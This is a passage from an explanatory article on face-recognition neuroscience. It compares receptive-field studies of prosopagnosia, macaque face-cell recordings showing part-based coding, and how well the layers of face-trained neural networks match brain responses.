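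The idea became influential, and Avidan and Behrmann (2021) reviewed it as part of a wider account of the condition. But *Developmental prosopagnosics have normal spatial integration in posterior ventral face-selective regions* (2025) compared the pRFs of 20 people with prosopagnosia and 20 controls and found no significant difference. This larger study was published by eLife as a preprint with reviews. The two groups' pRFs were similar in size and position, covered similar areas, and grew in the same way with distance from the centre of gaze. pRF size in the face-selective regions was not significantly related to scores on a standard face memory test.

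| | Witthoft and colleagues | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| People with prosopagnosia | 7 | 20 |
| Controls | 15 | 20 |
| Mapping pictures | Black-and-white checkerboards | Colour pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places |
| Width of the area mapped | About 30° | 14.7° |
| Mapping time per person | About 15 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Model | Additive (n = 1) | n estimated from the data |
| Variance explained in the mid-fusiform region | About 7% | 33% |

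The choice of pictures may be the most important difference. Face-selective regions respond weakly to checkerboards, which makes estimates of their receptive fields unstable. The model fit better in the larger study, which suggests that the estimates from that study are more reliable, although some of the improvement may come from leaving out voxels where the model explained less than 20% of the variance. The exponent is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because it was similar in the two groups.

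The null result makes it unlikely that people with prosopagnosia generally have fields a third of the normal size. One of the study's reviewers pointed out that it doesn't show their fields are exactly normal. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of 20 people with 20 others has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, but only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. The researchers agreed to look into analyses that could measure the evidence for no difference and to adjust the title.

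Another reviewer noted that the mid-fusiform region was missing from the analysis for six people with prosopagnosia but only two controls. These counts applied only to the left hemisphere, and the researchers replied that they had excluded the region when too few voxels fitted the pRF model, not because it wasn't face-selective enough. The other five face-selective regions were present in similar numbers of people in both groups. The groups could still differ in voxels that the model describes poorly, or in the connections between regions, which pRFs don't measure.

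The result also does not refute the idea that large receptive fields make holistic perception possible in most people. Some studies have found weaker holistic effects in people with prosopagnosia, while others have found normal ones. If many people with the condition have intact holistic perception, the receptive field account would predict that they have normal fields.

In a behavioural experiment, Tsantani and colleagues (2020) tested the small-field explanation more directly. They showed people with prosopagnosia and controls famous faces, either whole or through a moving window that revealed only a small area at a time. If people with prosopagnosia can integrate information only over small areas, the window should have impaired their recognition less than that of controls. But it impaired recognition by about the same amount in both groups.

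The larger study did find weaker face selectivity in people with prosopagnosia, and the difference was significant in three of the six regions. The researchers suggest that the deficit may come from what the neurons respond to rather than how much of the visual field they cover. The same distinction applies to FC6 units in VGG-Face. They all have the same receptive field, so they respond differently only because their weights and constants differ.

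### Neurons that prefer one part

Recordings from monkeys can show how individual neurons respond to parts of a face. The macaque temporal lobe contains several face patches, areas rich in face-selective neurons, arranged roughly from back to front. In a patch near the back, Issa and DiCarlo (2012) found that a single eye within a face outline drove nearly all the face-selective neurons almost as well as a full face. These neurons combined features roughly linearly. In the middle patch, *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone, 2009) found coding that was both part-based and holistic. From this trend, one would expect neurons further forward to be even more holistic.

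Waidmann, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, found the opposite. They cut up photographs of ten monkeys and combined every upper inner face, including the eyes, with every lower inner face, including the mouth, to make 100 realistic faces. They combined inner faces with outer faces, heads with bodies, and monkeys with backgrounds in the same way. Over one to two weeks, they recorded each neuron's responses to 1,350 images, showing each image at least ten times. Of the 403 neurons recorded, 208 were face-selective.

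This design varies the eyes and mouth independently, as the proposed test of VGG-Face would. A two-way analysis of variance then separates the effects of the eyes, the mouth and their interaction. If a neuron responded only to one monkey's eyes combined with that monkey's mouth, the interaction would account for 82% of the variation across the 100 faces, and the eyes and mouth for 9% each. In one typical neuron, the eyes accounted for about 38% of the total variance, the mouth for 2% and the interaction for no more than 2%. Interactions were small throughout the population.

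Of the 208 face-selective neurons, 135 preferred the eyes, the mouth or the outer face. A neuron that preferred one monkey's eyes usually still preferred them when they appeared in another monkey's face, on another body and against another background. In the smallest of these pictures, the eyes took up only 0.3% of the image.

Small receptive fields are unlikely to explain the preference for eyes. The monkeys always looked at a point between the eyes in the picture, so a neuron with a small field at the centre of gaze might seem to prefer eyes. But the preferences persisted as head width varied from 3° to 9°, even though the mouth was much closer to the centre of gaze in the smallest pictures. Such a field also would not explain why a neuron preferred one monkey's eyes to another's.

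The experiment could have missed integration within a region, such as between the eyes and eyebrows, because these stayed together. It could also have missed interactions that appear only when much of the face is hidden. But it is good evidence against the idea that neurons at the front of the system identify faces by responding to particular combinations of eyes and mouth.

Waidmann and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile their findings with holistic perception. Neurons might encode combinations by firing at the same time, which average firing rates would not reveal. Integration might instead happen in the middle patches, or in later areas such as the perirhinal cortex, which receives input from the face patches. Gregg, Koyano and colleagues have since recorded from the perirhinal cortex in two monkeys (*Comparing visual responses in frontal versus temporal cortex macaque face patch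 neurons*, 2026). In their preliminary analysis, neurons there, like those in the anterior medial patch, depended more on local features than neurons in the frontal lobe did. This makes the perirhinal cortex a less likely site for integration and the frontal patches a more plausible one, but the abstract gives no figures for interactions.

Objects that look like faces offer another way to compare perception with neural responses. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from eight monkeys looking at such objects. They cut each picture into quarters and rearranged them, which made the faces much harder for people to see. Face cells still responded more strongly to these pictures than to similarly scrambled pictures of ordinary objects, mainly because of the parts that stood for eyes. Human ratings of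 how face-like the original objects looked explained only about 0% to 2% of the variation in the cells' responses.

The ratings came from people and the recordings from monkeys, so a difference between species could explain part of the mismatch. Gregg and colleagues also found only weak responses to face-like objects in all four areas they recorded from. But both sets of results give reason not to infer how neurons work from what people perceive. A later area could produce holistic perception by combining signals from many neurons that each respond to one part.

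### Which layers resemble which parts of the brain?

If the brain builds up identity in stages, as a face network does, early layers should resemble early visual areas and late layers should resemble later ones. The match Wang and colleagues found between VGG-Face and neural recordings partly supports this. The match with monkey inferotemporal cortex fell towards the output layer, while the match with the human amygdala and hippocampus rose steadily and peaked at that layer. The monkey data came from 53 channels in one animal, each recording several neurons together.

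The main human comparison used only the ten people whom the neurons encoded most often (45 pairs). Using all 50 people (1,225 pairs) produced a similar pattern, so the steady rise doesn't depend on the choice of ten. However, the result covers only celebrities, many of whom the patients could recognise.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, found that the last layers of face-trained networks matched brain responses poorly. They scanned people watching 707 four-second videos of strangers and compared the responses with three such networks, including a VGG-16. The layers that best matched face-selective regions came somewhat before the end. In ArcFace, the network they studied most closely, the correlation with the best layer was more than five times as high as with the final fully connected layer.

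These findings conflict less than they seem. Guo and colleagues studied face-selective cortex rather than the amygdala and hippocampus, and monkey recordings from inferotemporal cortex also matched the last layers less well. Late-intermediate layers strongly reflect gender, age and ethnicity, which people also relied on when arranging the videos by similarity. The final layers keep less of this information because they are used to tell individuals apart. Neurons that respond to known people may need to discard it too.

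Even the best matches in the video study were weak, with correlations below 0.1, although the brain responses were consistent enough to allow about 0.4 on average in face-selective regions. Networks trained on objects matched the brain about as well as those trained on faces. Movement may explain some of the shortfall, since the networks processed each frame separately. The social judgements people make about a face they watch for four seconds may also contribute.

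Receptive field size can't explain why the match falls sharply at the end of ArcFace. The best-matching layer comes after 30 blocks that each contain two 3 × 3 filters, nearly all working on positions eight pixels apart. By the formula used for VGG-Face, these blocks alone add more than 900 pixels to the receptive field, while the input picture is 112 pixels wide. Central units in that layer and all units in the final layer can therefore receive information from the whole face, so the difference in match must come from what the layers compute.

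Matching a brain area to a single layer also assumes that the area uses one code throughout its response, but Shi and colleagues found that face cells switch codes after about 100 milliseconds. The switch probably depends on connections between nearby neurons, and VGG-Face has no such connections within a layer. Wang and colleagues averaged the monkey responses from 70 to 180 milliseconds, which probably includes both codes, so the best-matching layer could differ before and after the switch.
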